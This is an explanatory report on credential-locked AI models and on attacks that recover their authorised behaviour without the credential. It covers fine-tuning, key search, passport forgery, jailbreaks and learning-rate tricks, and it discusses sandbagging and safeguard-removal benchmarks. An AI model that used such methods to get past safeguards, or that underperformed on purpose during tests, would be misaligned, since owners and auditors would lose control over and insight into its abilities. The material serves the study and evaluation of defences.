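# Credential-locked AI models and cheap attacks that restore their authorised behaviour

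## What a credential lock is and who tries to open it

A credential-locked model is an AI model that performs well only for someone who holds a secret, such as a password, a digital key or a missing piece of the model itself. For example, a language model might write working code when the user's prompt contains a password and poor code when it does not. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built such a model from DeepSeek's seven-billion-parameter coding model. They trained it further so that without the password it copied the weak answers of Pythia-1B, a model about a seventh of its size, while with the password it still wrote code at full strength. Someone who didn't know about the password would probably conclude that the model was bad at programming.

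The credential is the secret that an authorised user holds, in this case the password. The lock is the training that makes good answers depend on the credential. In other designs, the lock is a direct change to the model's weights, the numbers that it learns in training and that determine what it does. The model shows its authorised behaviour when given the credential and otherwise shows its locked behaviour, which can be a refusal, a weak answer or plain noise. A restoration attack is an attempt to get the authorised behaviour without having the credential, and the main question about any lock is whether such an attack can be cheap.

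A credential lock deliberately hides an ability instead of deleting it, because the authorised user still needs it. The ability therefore has to stay in the model, unless the owner withholds part of the model. Developers sometimes try to remove a dangerous ability for everyone, but Greenblatt and colleagues point to a growing body of work in which the ability was only hidden and came back when users found the right prompt.

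Greenblatt and colleagues distinguish between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the capability if some reasonable prompt gets it to do so, where "reasonable" rules out prompts that supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but couldn't include a French-English dictionary. A password-locked model possesses a capability that it doesn't exhibit by default and that is hidden from anyone who doesn't know which prompt brings it out.

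### Where the credential sits

Locks differ most in where the owner puts the credential, and that choice largely determines which attacks make sense. The notation f(W, q) means the answer that a model with weights W gives to a question q.

When the credential is part of the input, the authorised user adds a secret s to the question q and gets f(W, s + q) instead of f(W, q). The weights W are the same in both cases. For a language model, s is usually a word or phrase. For an image model, it can be a pattern laid over the picture. This mechanism is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants in a model during training to set off bad behaviour later, except that in a lock the owner plants the trigger to set off behaviour the owner wants. Some researchers call such schemes "positive backdoors". Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, want to retire that label because readers can easily take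 it for a claim of safety. They want people to presume any such protective claim "not secure by default" until someone has tested it rigorously.

A credential can also be a rearrangement of the model's weights. In *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) train models whose key is a list of swaps between small blocks of weights, covering about 5% of the model. The question q stays the same, and the user gets f(W′, q), where W′ contains the same numbers as W in a different order. Much of the appeal is that users can't carry out a swap by typing something into the prompt.

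The owner can also publish most of the model and withhold some of the weights. The credential is then the missing part V, and the authorised user runs f(W + V, q), where the plus sign means fitting the two parts together. El Feghali and colleagues discuss two systems with separable modules, AdapterSwap and FlexOlmo, in which whoever runs the model can decide which modules to include. In defending their own rival design, they object that a release with parts missing defeats the purpose of publishing the weights, and that the missing part is large to distribute. By their calculation, an add-on module with 1% of the parameters of a 100-billion-parameter model would take up about 2 gigabytes, compared with about 270 kilobytes for their list of swaps. Withholding weights does have a security advantage, because an attacker can't uncover weights that aren't in the file and has to rebuild them.

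The credential may also be a vetted account, checked outside the model, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their strongest models in 2026. OpenAI's programme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. On OpenAI's current list, ordinary customers and Blue members get GPT-6.2 Astra with standard safeguards, while an approved Red organisation that switches Daybreak on gets fewer refusals from the same model. GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model, requires an additional, separate approval. Individual members must pass a government ID check and, since September 2026, log in with a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Anthropic releases one model under two names, Claude Fable 5.1 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The two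 share "identical model weights", according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), but have different safeguards around the model. The 5.2 versions released in November follow the same pattern. When Fable's filters block a request, such as one for a software exploit, Anthropic serves an answer from another model, Opus 4.8, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Security professionals apply for Mythos through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has three tiers, the upper two open only to organisations.

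### What the attacker has to work with

An account check works while the company runs the model on its own machines, because every request passes through the company's software before reaching the model. It fails once somebody else has the weights. Fable and Mythos have the same weights, so a thief who copied them would have at least what a Mythos customer has. An account check also can't restrict people who download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published for others to run and alter. A lock inside the weights therefore really matters only when someone else holds the weights or can change them.

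Li and Kim largely accept that owners should rely on ordinary security rather than secret trigger phrases, since cryptographic access control and platform monitoring can give stronger guarantees. But they argue that triggers still need testing, because owners may adopt them anyway for being cheap and easy to deploy.

Before judging a lock, it helps to know what the attacker has access to. Some attackers can only send queries and read the outputs, without seeing the weights. According to Li and Kim, SudoLM was designed with this kind of attacker in mind. In SudoLM, a secret phrase gives access to restricted knowledge, such as medical answers.

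A customer of a fine-tuning service can also change the model, without ever holding the model file. The customer uploads a dataset, the company trains the model further on it, and the customer uses the result. SafeTrigger, another scheme that Li and Kim examine, is for this setting, and its secret is a phrase that the company keeps hidden from the customer. The company mixes safety examples containing the phrase into the customer's training data, then puts the phrase before every later prompt to restore safe behaviour that the customer's data may have eroded.

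An attacker with the full weights can retrain the model and choose its prompts. El Feghali and colleagues assume this attacker because they design for open release. Instructional Fingerprinting assumes the same attacker. Its method has a publisher plant a trigger in a model to prove later that a copy is theirs, even after the copier has retrained it.

A lock can hold against one of these attackers and fail against another. El Feghali and colleagues say password schemes have a structural weakness because someone without the password can fine-tune the model into its authorised behaviour. That criticism seems right for a password lock on a published model, but it is much weaker for SudoLM on a company's own servers if the company doesn't let customers fine-tune.

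### The attacks

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on a small dataset. In the supervised version, the attacker collects demonstrations (questions paired with good answers), and training adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble them. The attacker needs good answers but no password. Greenblatt and colleagues took most of theirs from GPT-4 or from the answer keys of the test sets. A variant called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses less compute because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which contain far fewer numbers to adjust.

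Sometimes the attacker has no good answers for the model to imitate but can tell a good answer from a bad one. For instance, a program can check whether code runs correctly even if the attacker can't write that code. The attacker can then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces attempts, the checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. This works only if the locked model occasionally produces a good answer, so it fails on a model that outputs pure noise. Both kinds of fine-tuning require the weights or a service that trains the model on the attacker's behalf.

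An attacker who can only query the model is limited to prompting, which doesn't change the weights. They may try to guess the credential, put worked examples in the prompt, or write a jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets around a model's restrictions. Prompting is a sensible thing to try against a secret phrase, because at least one input opens the lock and others may too. If the owner has instead rearranged or withheld the weights, there may be no input that opens it.

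An attacker who has the full weights can also edit them directly or alter the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes for each input. A password lock has to leave some trace in the activations, because the model must compute something different when the password is present. An attacker who finds that trace can alter it while the model runs, or change the weights that produce it, perhaps without any training. Not every lock has been tested against this sort of attack. El Feghali and colleagues, for example, list activation-level analysis among the things an attacker with enough computing power could try against their key, but they did not test it.

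### Owners and auditors

Some of the people who work on these locks want them to hold. A developer might want to publish a model that anyone can use but restrict parts of it to authorised users. El Feghali and colleagues give the examples of advanced virology and knowledge from private or licensed data. At present the developer has to remove those parts for everyone or keep the model behind a closed service, which doesn't work for an organisation that must run the model on its own machines for privacy reasons. Li and Kim also have in mind individuals and small organisations that can now build their own models and worry about theft and unauthorised use.

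AI developers decide whether a model is safe to release partly by testing it for dangerous abilities, but a test can miss an ability that the model has. Greenblatt and colleagues cite earlier work by Perez and colleagues, who found that some language models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, which is a sort of accidental lock. Greenblatt and colleagues also worry that a company could hide a model's abilities from an inspector, much as Volkswagen hid the emissions of its cars, or that a capable model could deliberately perform below its ability during a test, which people in the field call sandbagging.

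Elicitation methods, which are techniques for drawing out what a model can do, are hard to evaluate on ordinary models because nobody knows which abilities they missed. With a locked model, experimenters can enter the password to see its full ability, then check how much of that ability a method finds without the password.

If a handful of demonstrations opens a lock, the owner has a broken product, but an auditor looking for hidden abilities has a test that works. Greenblatt and colleagues point out, however, that a password lock may follow one simple rule, while a model could hide an ability for reasons that depend on context in much more complicated ways. They also did not model a developer who deliberately makes a model resist fine-tuning, which would be roughly like the Volkswagen case. Auditors should therefore treat these experiments as better evidence about abilities that a test overlooks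 than about abilities that somebody is trying to conceal.

Owners and auditors share a problem, because enough fine-tuning can teach a model things it never knew. If an attacker could have got the same result from any similar model with the same effort, they haven't gained anything the owner's lock was protecting. Similarly, an auditor who trains an ability into a model learns little about what the model could do beforehand. Greenblatt and colleagues note that in earlier work on undoing safety training, it isn't always clear whether fine-tuning brought out a hidden ability or taught it again. A recovery figure (the share of the gap between locked and authorised performance that an attack closes) can't distinguish the two unless it is compared with the result of the same attack on a similar model that never had the locked ability.

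## How recovery is measured

An attack that raises a locked model's test score from 25% to 79% sounds impressive, but it means less if an authorised user of the same model scores 99%. The recovery figure, R, takes the authorised score into account:

R = (attacked score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The attacked score is the model's score after the attack, without the credential. The floor is the locked model's score before the attack, also without the credential, and the ceiling is its score with the credential. All three scores have to come from the same test. If R = 0, the attack did not raise the score, and if R = 1, the attacker does as well as an authorised user. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, use this formula for models that they trained to do badly on science questions.

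Suppose a locked model scores 25% without its password and 85% with it, and an attacker who fine-tunes it raises its score without the password to 79%. Then R = (79 − 25) / (85 − 25) = 54/60 = 0.90, which makes the lock appear broken. But suppose a control model that never had the locked ability reaches 61% after training on the same examples, which is 36/60, or 0.60, on the same scale. The examples alone can produce that much improvement, so at most 0.30 of the recovery can be credited to the ability the lock hid.

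Burns and colleagues introduced the ratio in 2023, before it was used on locks, as "performance gap recovered". They used it to study how much a strong model can learn from a weak model's labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that their ceiling comes from a separate model trained on correct labels. A lock's floor and ceiling usually come from the same model, without and with its credential. This makes the ceiling more trustworthy for locks, but the calculation can go wrong in the same ways.

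R is unstable when the gap between the floor and the ceiling is small. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% on 500 maths questions and the ceiling model 19.6%. Ten more correct answers from the model being tested would raise its score by 2 points and R by about 0.24. R is meaningless if the floor is above the ceiling, as in *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024), where a weak model scored 0.894 on a commonsense test and the supposed ceiling scored 0.891. Tan and colleagues avoid these problems by including a trained lock in their study only if its locked and authorised scores differ by at least 20 percentage points.

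A very low floor can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Some locks train the model to deliberately pick wrong answers, which can push its score below chance. If such a lock had a floor of 5% and a ceiling of 85% on four-option questions, an attack that merely made the model guess at random would raise its score to 25%, giving an R of 0.25. The raw scores are therefore worth requesting along with the ratio.

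### What to compare an attack with

Greenblatt and colleagues use the locked model's performance with its password as the ceiling, which is the natural comparison for an owner who wants to know whether an attacker gets what customers get. But locking can damage a model. When the researchers gave each subject area its own password, the model did worse with the right password, and better without one, than a model with a single password for everything. An attack on a damaged model could reach R = 1 and still leave the attacker with a worse model than the owner started with.

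Comparing with the original model before locking shows how much quality the owner gave up. The original model's score also serves as the upper reference point for defences that try to remove an ability for everyone, since those have no credential and so no authorised score. The experimenter has to choose the right original, though. Greenblatt and colleagues generally trained their strong models to improve at the task before using them as the pattern for authorised behaviour, so the base model's score would have been too low a reference point.

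The control model separates restoring an ability from teaching it, and El Feghali and colleagues include a three-checkpoint version of this control in their tests of their weight-swapping key. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) taught BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, to tell world news from business news, then trained it to lose that ability. It needed 252 training steps on average to regain the ability, while a network with random weights still hadn't gained it after 1,000. This suggests that much of the ability had survived.

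However, a copy of BERT-Tiny that had never had the news training needed only 75 steps. General pretraining was enough for fast learning, and the scrubbed model, which had learned the ability and lost it, was slower. The copy was a poor control because it scored only 34% on other news topics, where the scrubbed model scored 96%. So the experiment can't show how much of the original ability survived, but it weakens the conclusion drawn from the random network.

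Another control keeps the locked model but replaces the good training examples with bad ones. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned their locked models on answers from the weak model they had been trained to imitate when locked. Scores rose slightly on two of the four tasks, even though the examples were no better than what the models were already producing, so some training loosens a password lock regardless of its content. Good demonstrations had a much larger effect, so this loosening doesn't account for the main results.

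An attacker may care less about the lock than about whether the model was worth stealing. Experimenters can test this by training a new model from scratch on the attacker's data with the attacker's budget. This comparison matters for GoodDiffusion, a lock on image-generating models. Suppose the new model reaches 80% in the invented example. R is 0.90, so the lock is broken by the owner's measure, but the theft is worthless because the attacker could have done slightly better without the stolen file.

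R can also understate what the attacker gained. An attack that reaches only 43% has R = 0.30, and the owner might reasonably call that a success for the lock. But if a model trained from scratch on the same data reaches 27%, the stolen file still gave the attacker 16 points. For language models, training from scratch on a few hundred examples is a very weak comparison, and a sensible attacker would start from a free open-weight model. A control built from such a model is therefore both a scientific check and the attacker's realistic alternative to the stolen file. Compared with the invented control at 61%, the attack that reached 79% gained 18 points.

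### Refusals and quality

If a lock works by making the model refuse, an attacker can stop the refusals without getting good answers, because the training used in the attack may also damage the model's ability to answer well. A test that counts only refusals would still record a complete success.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine attacks on 21 open-weight models in *TamperBench*. They scored the harmfulness of each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on how willing, specific and convincing it was. Some attacked models scored as very harmful although they had lost so much general ability that they might be of little practical help. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted an attack only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, fell by no more than a tenth. Even with that condition, at least one attack on each model pushed its harmfulness score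 above 0.74.

That condition suits ordinary safety training, where the model's general ability makes its answers dangerous, but it isn't quite enough for a credential lock. A model could keep its general knowledge and stop refusing medical questions while still answering them badly, so the test has to measure the locked ability. An owner also shouldn't rely on a bypass to make the model's answers worse. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models lose less quality when someone bypasses their safeguards. The average loss was 33.1% for the weakest model they tested and 7.7% for the strongest.

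### Attack budgets

Since enough training can teach a model almost anything, a claim that a lock holds is meaningful only if it specifies the attacker's resources. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) compares this to the ratings for burglary-resistant safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes.

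For fine-tuning, the budget includes the number of examples, the number of training steps, the computing power and the amount of tuning. In each step, the training program processes a batch of examples and then adjusts the weights once. Step counts from different studies are hard to compare because the batches differ in size. Qi and colleagues ran some attacks for 1,000 steps with 64 examples in each, processing 64,000 examples in total. Rosati and colleagues ran one for 293 steps with four examples in each, for a total of 1,172. An attack with very few examples may still take a fair number of steps, since Greenblatt and colleagues got their best results by going over a small set of demonstrations many times.

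Large step counts can also sound more expensive than they are. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that 10,000 fine-tuning steps in one well-known study probably cost about $200. That isn't much of a barrier to a serious attacker, although the model was fairly small and it is still unclear how the number of steps needed grows with model size.

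Tuning is the part of the budget that researchers most easily neglect. The attacker has to choose a learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, and many smaller settings, and a bad choice can make a weak lock look strong. Developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, according to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, while the best defences last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Hossain and colleagues run 40 trials with different settings for each pair of attack and model, and keep the most harmful result that meets their quality condition.

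Qi and colleagues found that small changes to an attack can overturn a claim that a defence resists it. They tested RepNoise, a defence that scrambles a model's internal representations of harmful questions, using its developers' own released model, code, data and settings. Their only change was to shuffle the training examples. They ran the attack five times, and at two of the learning rates the most harmful run scored almost the same as the original model without the defence. They found the same problem with TAR, whose developers had claimed resistance for up to 5,000 steps. Different training software, small changes of settings or a slightly different prompt format could also change whether a defence appeared to work. The developers' figures for RepNoise were reproducible, but they came from an attack with no randomness, whereas a real attacker can rerun the attack with the examples in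 a different order.

The control model needs the same tuning as the locked one. If an experimenter tries 40 settings on the locked model and one on the control, the control will probably do worse than it could, and the experimenter will credit too much of the recovery to the hidden ability.

### A layer that only looked blocked

An October 2026 experiment by Rosati and colleagues shows how an untuned attack can mislead. They used Pythia-160M, a small language model, to sort news articles into four topics. They kept the language model's weights fixed and added a layer that turned its output into a list of features, v, followed by a matrix A that processed those features and a fixed classifier. They multiplied the feature layer by a number s, so that A received s × v, and set A to zero. The models' outputs were therefore identical at every value of s and contained no information about an article's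 topic.

Each attack trained only A, for 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Rosati and colleagues counted the steps until the model classified 70% of a validation set correctly, and repeated each attack five times. The last column below gives the learning rate that would cancel the scaling.

| Scale s | Median steps to reach 70% | Test accuracy after 500 steps | Rate that cancels the scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
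| 1 | 1 | 85.3% | 0.1 |
| 0.125 | 11 | 82.5% | 6.4 |
| 0.02 | 306 | 83.1% | 250 |
| 0.015 | not reached | 66.0% | 444 |
| 0.01 | not reached | 31.4% | 1,000 |
| 0 | not reached | 26.5% | none |

The attack slows down at small scales entirely because of the learning rate, as a little algebra shows. The first three columns alone could suggest that scaling the layer below about 0.02 blocks the attack, because at 0.01 the model barely beats the 25% expected from guessing.

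The model's output depends on A only through the product B = s × A. Let g be the gradient of the error with respect to B, which describes how the error changes as B changes. The gradient with respect to A is then s × g. With learning rate η, a training step changes A by −η × s × g and therefore changes B by −η × s² × g. The factor s appears twice because it shrinks both the adjustment to A and the effect of that adjustment on the output. With s = 0.01 and η = 0.1, each step changes B as much as training B directly with a learning rate of 0.00001 would.

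An attacker can remove the scaled layer's protection by setting the learning rate to 0.1/s², which cancels both factors. B then follows the same path, step by step, as it did when s was 1, apart from rounding errors. Rosati and colleagues derived this equivalence and did not run the rescaled attacks separately, but the derivation is exact for this simple set-up.

If the scale is exactly zero, however, the gradient is also zero, so A never changes at any learning rate. This stops only an attacker who trains A and nothing else, and Rosati and colleagues do not claim wider resistance. An attacker with all the weights could train or replace the zeroed layer. An owner using this as a lock would also need to give authorised users the real layer separately, which amounts to withholding part of the model.

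Results from larger models can be misleading in a similar way. Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on the same biology questions. One version had been trained on ordinary data and the other on data from which the developers had filtered dangerous biology. On questions not used in the fine-tuning, the ordinary model scored 60.0% and the filtered model 45.3%. This gap may not be due to filtering, because the scores also depended on how the weights were written before fine-tuning. Rewriting some of them without changing any answers raised the filtered model's score after fine-tuning to 54.0%, and a similar rewrite lowered the ordinary model's to 42.7%.

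These results come from three runs each with 100 test questions, so the small difference between 42.7% and 45.3% could easily be chance. The runs also used the simplest training method, and one that adapts its step sizes might respond differently. Still, the filtered model is the control because it never saw the material, and its apparent disadvantage shrank considerably although its knowledge had not changed, so one comparison at one setting is weak evidence of what a lock has hidden.

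### Scoring the answers

A test can have the model choose an answer from a list or write its own. Multiple-choice answers are quick and easy to mark, and Tan and colleagues, who restored abilities by editing activations, scored a single answer letter. A correct letter doesn't show that the model can explain the answer or produce anything useful. For their coding and maths tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues had the model write a full solution and measured the share of problems it got right. A full solution is closer to what an authorised user would want from the model.

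Free-form answers are harder to mark automatically. Greenblatt and colleagues also asked models to explain what was wrong with a piece of code, and accepted an explanation if a language model's numerical summaries of it and of a reference explanation were close enough. Two explanations could presumably be close in this sense while only one is right. In a separate experiment, they trained models to write code that another AI model rated highly. The ratings sped up learning at first, but the code eventually got worse, because the top-rated code wasn't always correct.

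Fluency needs to be tested separately, because an attack may leave a model able to answer multiple-choice questions correctly but unable to write a readable paragraph, or able to write fluent prose that is wrong. Hossain and colleagues defend their use of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, by noting that when its score fell by at least a tenth, scores on tests of conversation, instruction-following, maths and coding also fell by that much in 79–89% of cases. This is reassuring about attacks that lower the MMLU-Pro score, but it doesn't cover an attack that leaves that score unchanged and ruins the model's writing.

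The final test must use questions that the attacker didn't train on, or the score will partly measure memorisation. In the biology experiment, the filtered model with rewritten weights scored 69.3% on its training questions and 54.0% on the others. Tan and colleagues also use a separate set of questions to choose where in the model to intervene, since choosing with the test questions would favour a place that happened to work well on those questions.

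Repeated runs matter because training involves chance, for example in the order of the data. Greenblatt and colleagues average over three runs and report the uncertainty. An average describes a method fairly, but an attacker can run the method several times and keep the best copy, so an owner should also look at the best run. On a small test, the best copy's score will be partly due to luck, so it is sensible to retest that copy on fresh questions.

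An attacker can also choose when to stop training. On some tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues got higher scores from training on a few weak answers than on many, so a test at the end of a long run could miss the model's best performance. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, deals with this by measuring behaviour throughout fine-tuning instead of only before and after.

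## Image models locked by a secret key

Some of the first credential locks were for image classifiers, which sort pictures into categories such as "ship" or "dog". *An Overview of Compressible and Learnable Image Transformation with Secret Key* (2022) credits Chen and Wu with the first lock that controlled access to a model. In their method, a second network adds a secret disturbance to each picture, and the classifier works well only on disturbed pictures. The owner had to train this second network along with the classifier. Later designs used a short key instead. These classifiers are small enough that researchers can train a fresh one to compare with a stolen one, which they can rarely afford to do with a large language model.

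### Shuffled pictures

AprilPyone and Kiya (2020), in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection*, locked a classifier by scrambling its pictures. They used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 of them for training. Their program cuts each photograph into square blocks of M by M pixels and lists the numbers in each block, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A block of 2 by 2 pixels therefore gives a list b of 12 numbers. The key determines a reordering v of the 12 positions, and the scrambled list b′ is

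b′(k) = b(v(k)).

The program reorders the contents of every block in every picture the same way, then puts the blocks back in their places. The owner trains the network only on these scrambled pictures. When an authorised user scrambles new pictures with the same key, the network gets 94.70% of them right, compared with 95.45% for an unlocked network. When someone feeds in unscrambled pictures, it gets 34.39% right.

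Larger blocks allow many more keys but make the pictures harder to learn from. A block of 12 numbers can be reordered in about 479 million ways, and for a block of 4 by 4 pixels the count has 62 digits. With blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, accuracy with the right key falls to 86.98%.

The same two researchers (the first one's name appears in both orders) tried two other transformations in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021). One inverts the brightness values at secretly chosen positions in each block, and the other encrypts them. Some settings barely locked the model. With inversion in 16-by-16 blocks, the network still classified 89.00% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, against 92.68% with the key. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million larger photographs, a network locked by shuffling 2-by-2 blocks still scored 40.35% on ordinary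 pictures, against 73.00% with the key, probably because such small blocks change little in a large photograph.

AprilPyone and Kiya (2021), in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model Using Feature Maps*, moved the shuffling from the picture to the network's feature maps, which are grids of numbers that the network computes from the picture at intermediate stages. An early stage has 64 maps, so a 2-by-2 block across all of them holds 256 numbers and allows far more possible keys than a block of the picture. Authorised users also lose less accuracy. Wherever in the network the researchers applied the shuffling, accuracy was between 94.83% and 95.39% with the key and no better than guessing without it.

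### Retraining without the key

In the 2020 attack, the thief invents a key, scrambles a small set of training pictures with it, and trains the stolen network on them for 30 epochs (passes through the set) to try to make it accept the forged key. In the 2021 attack on feature maps, the thief also trains for 30 epochs but tries to make the network work without any key. AprilPyone and Kiya also ran the 2021 attack on their earlier pixel-shuffling lock. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent.

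| Lock and attack | With key | Without key | After 100 images | After 500 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, 2-by-2 blocks, forged key (2020) | 94.70 | 34.39 | 18.59 | 34.44 | 46.45 |
| Pixels, 4-by-4 blocks, forged key (2020) | 92.26 | 27.11 | 13.33 | 30.54 | 45.46 |
| Pixels, 8-by-8 blocks, forged key (2020) | 86.98 | 15.70 | 12.57 | 33.08 | 40.22 |
| Pixels, 2-by-2 blocks, key removed (2021) | 94.76 | 31.43 | 33.89 | 70.69 | 78.01 |
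| First feature maps, key removed (2021) | 94.83 | 9.94 | 18.47 | 55.38 | 69.42 |
| Last feature maps, key removed (2021) | 95.21 | 1.30 | 87.43 | 73.28 | 94.63 |

The forged-key attack looks weak. With 100 images, it gave the thief worse results than feeding ordinary photographs to the unmodified network. With 1,000 images, it recovered only 0.20 of the gap for the smallest blocks. AprilPyone and Kiya concluded in 2020 that their lock was robust against fine-tuning.

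They did not train a fresh network on the same images, but other work gives a rough idea of how well one would have done. Arora, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks*, trained a deeper network of the same family from scratch on small samples of CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 41.7% with 640 images and 49.1% with 1,280. The forged-key attack reached 46.45% with 1,000 images, which is about what a thief could have got by training a new network without the stolen model.

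That result is weak evidence that the lock is secure, because the attack was a poor one. The 2021 attack, on the same kind of lock with the same number of images and epochs, reached 78.01%, or R = 0.74. This is about 30 points more than a fresh network would probably manage, so the stolen weights helped a lot. A thief would therefore choose the 2021 attack. It may have worked better because ordinary photographs are an easier target than pictures scrambled with a second key. The locked network already did somewhat better on them (34.39% against 25.84%).

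The last row of the table shows the worst result for the owner. When the shuffle comes near the end of the network, everything before it still computes useful features, so the thief only has to repair the short part that follows. A hundred images were enough to reach 87.43%. The lower score with 500 images suggests that single runs vary a good deal, so the exact figures are uncertain. The lock on the first feature maps held up better, but a thief with 1,000 images could still recover much of the model's performance, scoring 69.42%.

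MaungMaung and Kiya also gave the forged-key attack 10,000 images, a fifth of the training set. Accuracy on the 4-by-4 pixel-shuffling lock rose to 86.31%, against 92.58% with the right key, so R was 0.90. They counted this as a success for the lock because the thief still didn't get full accuracy. That accuracy might well be enough for a thief, though it is unclear how much of it came from the stolen weights.

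A thief can also search for the key without any training. The search starts from a random key, swaps two positions, and keeps the swap if accuracy on some labelled pictures goes up. For 4-by-4 blocks there are only 1,128 pairs of positions to try. The search reached 25.66% accuracy against the pixel-shuffling lock and 80.97% against the encryption lock. The encrypted values carried almost no information, so the network relied on the unencrypted ones, and the thief only had to find their positions.

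The same search reached 89.30% on the lock in the last feature maps, although a block there has 2,048 numbers to reorder instead of 48. This attack assumes that the thief knows which stage the owner shuffled. Still, the result shows that the number of possible keys is a poor guide to safety, because a thief who can tell when a guess has improved doesn't need to try every key.

### Forged passports

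Fan, Ng and Chan put the secret in the network's arithmetic in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification* (2019). Many image networks contain normalisation layers, which multiply each channel of features by a scale γ and add a shift β. Ordinarily the model file stores both numbers. A "passport layer" instead computes them from the neighbouring weights W and a secret passport s:

γ = Avg(W ∗ s_γ), β = Avg(W ∗ s_β),

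where ∗ is the network's usual filtering operation (convolution) and Avg takes an average. Anyone without the passport lacks the right scales and shifts, so the network classifies badly. Training also makes the signs of the scales, plus or minus, match a signature that the owner has chosen, because the main purpose was to prove ownership in a dispute.

Fan and colleagues tested random passports, reverse-engineered passports and forgeries by insiders. Accuracy fell in all three cases, though the drop was not always large. In MaungMaung and Kiya's comparison, a reverse-engineered passport still gave 70% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94.62% with the real one.

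Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, found a much better forgery. Their thief has all the weights but not the passport, and needs to find only scales and shifts that work as well as the ones the passport would produce, rather than the passport itself. The model has far fewer scales and shifts than weights. Fan and colleagues had attributed the lock's resistance to the fact that scales rarely cross zero during training, so a scale that starts with the wrong sign tends to keep it. Chen and colleagues passed the scales through a small added network, which makes crossing zero easier, and trained only that network, the scales and the shifts.

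With 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, the attack raised the accuracy of an 18-layer network with 18 passport layers to 92.11%, compared with 94.81% with the real passport. With 1,000 images, AlexNet, an older classifier, reached 84.22%, compared with 90.20%. Training the scales and shifts directly gave 64.82%, so the added network accounts for much of the attack's success. If the floor is 10%, the accuracy of random guessing, R for the AlexNet attack with the added network is about 0.93.

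The thief doesn't need the owner's training images either. Chen and colleagues kept 10,000 CIFAR-10 images out of the locked network's training. An attack using all of them reached 92.17% accuracy, compared with 93.12% with the passport, and an attack using 2,000 reached 85.67%. The attack did less well on Caltech-256, a harder collection with many more categories. Using a tenth of the training data on a network with ten passport layers, it reached 47.85%, compared with 55.43% with the passport.

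Chen and colleagues did not train a fresh network for comparison. Arora and colleagues' figures suggest that one would probably not come close to 84% with 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, even allowing for the different network. So the thief probably benefited from stealing the model in this case, getting most of the accuracy with 2% of the training images.

### GoodDiffusion

The classifiers give an unauthorised user bad answers, but in *GoodDiffusion*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) wanted a model that gives no usable answer. They worked with diffusion bridge models, which turn one image into another in a series of small steps and can sharpen a low-resolution photograph, fill in missing parts or remove blur. Their locked model restores a picture only if the picture carries a valid signature, a faint pattern mixed into its pixels. For any other picture, it produces a fixed image containing a warning.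 Half of the training examples pair a signed picture with its correct restoration, and the other half pair an unsigned picture with the warning image.

They measure the protection by its Abuse Rate:

Abuse Rate = unsigned inputs that produce a good restoration / all unsigned inputs.

A restoration counts as good if its mean squared error (the average squared difference between its pixels and those of the correct picture) is below a set threshold. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the locked models had Abuse Rates of at most 0.06%.

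The simplest version uses the same signature k, a small patch of noise, for every picture. A thief who has the weights can search for a pattern N that, when added to pictures, makes the model restore them properly. Qin and colleagues tested this attack with 10,000 pairs of degraded and correct pictures and 100 optimisation steps. The resulting pattern resembled the real signature and raised the Abuse Rate to 98.52% for sharpening, 69.16% for filling in and 99.97% for deblurring.

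They also offer a proof that the search must end at N = k. It assumes that the pictures follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with mean μ. Signing them moves the mean to μ + k, while the thief's pattern moves it to μ + N, and a perfectly trained model responds identically to both only if N = k. The proof also assumes that the degraded picture and the correct one determine each other exactly. That assumption fails for sharpening and filling in, because shrinking a photograph or masking part of it discards information, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

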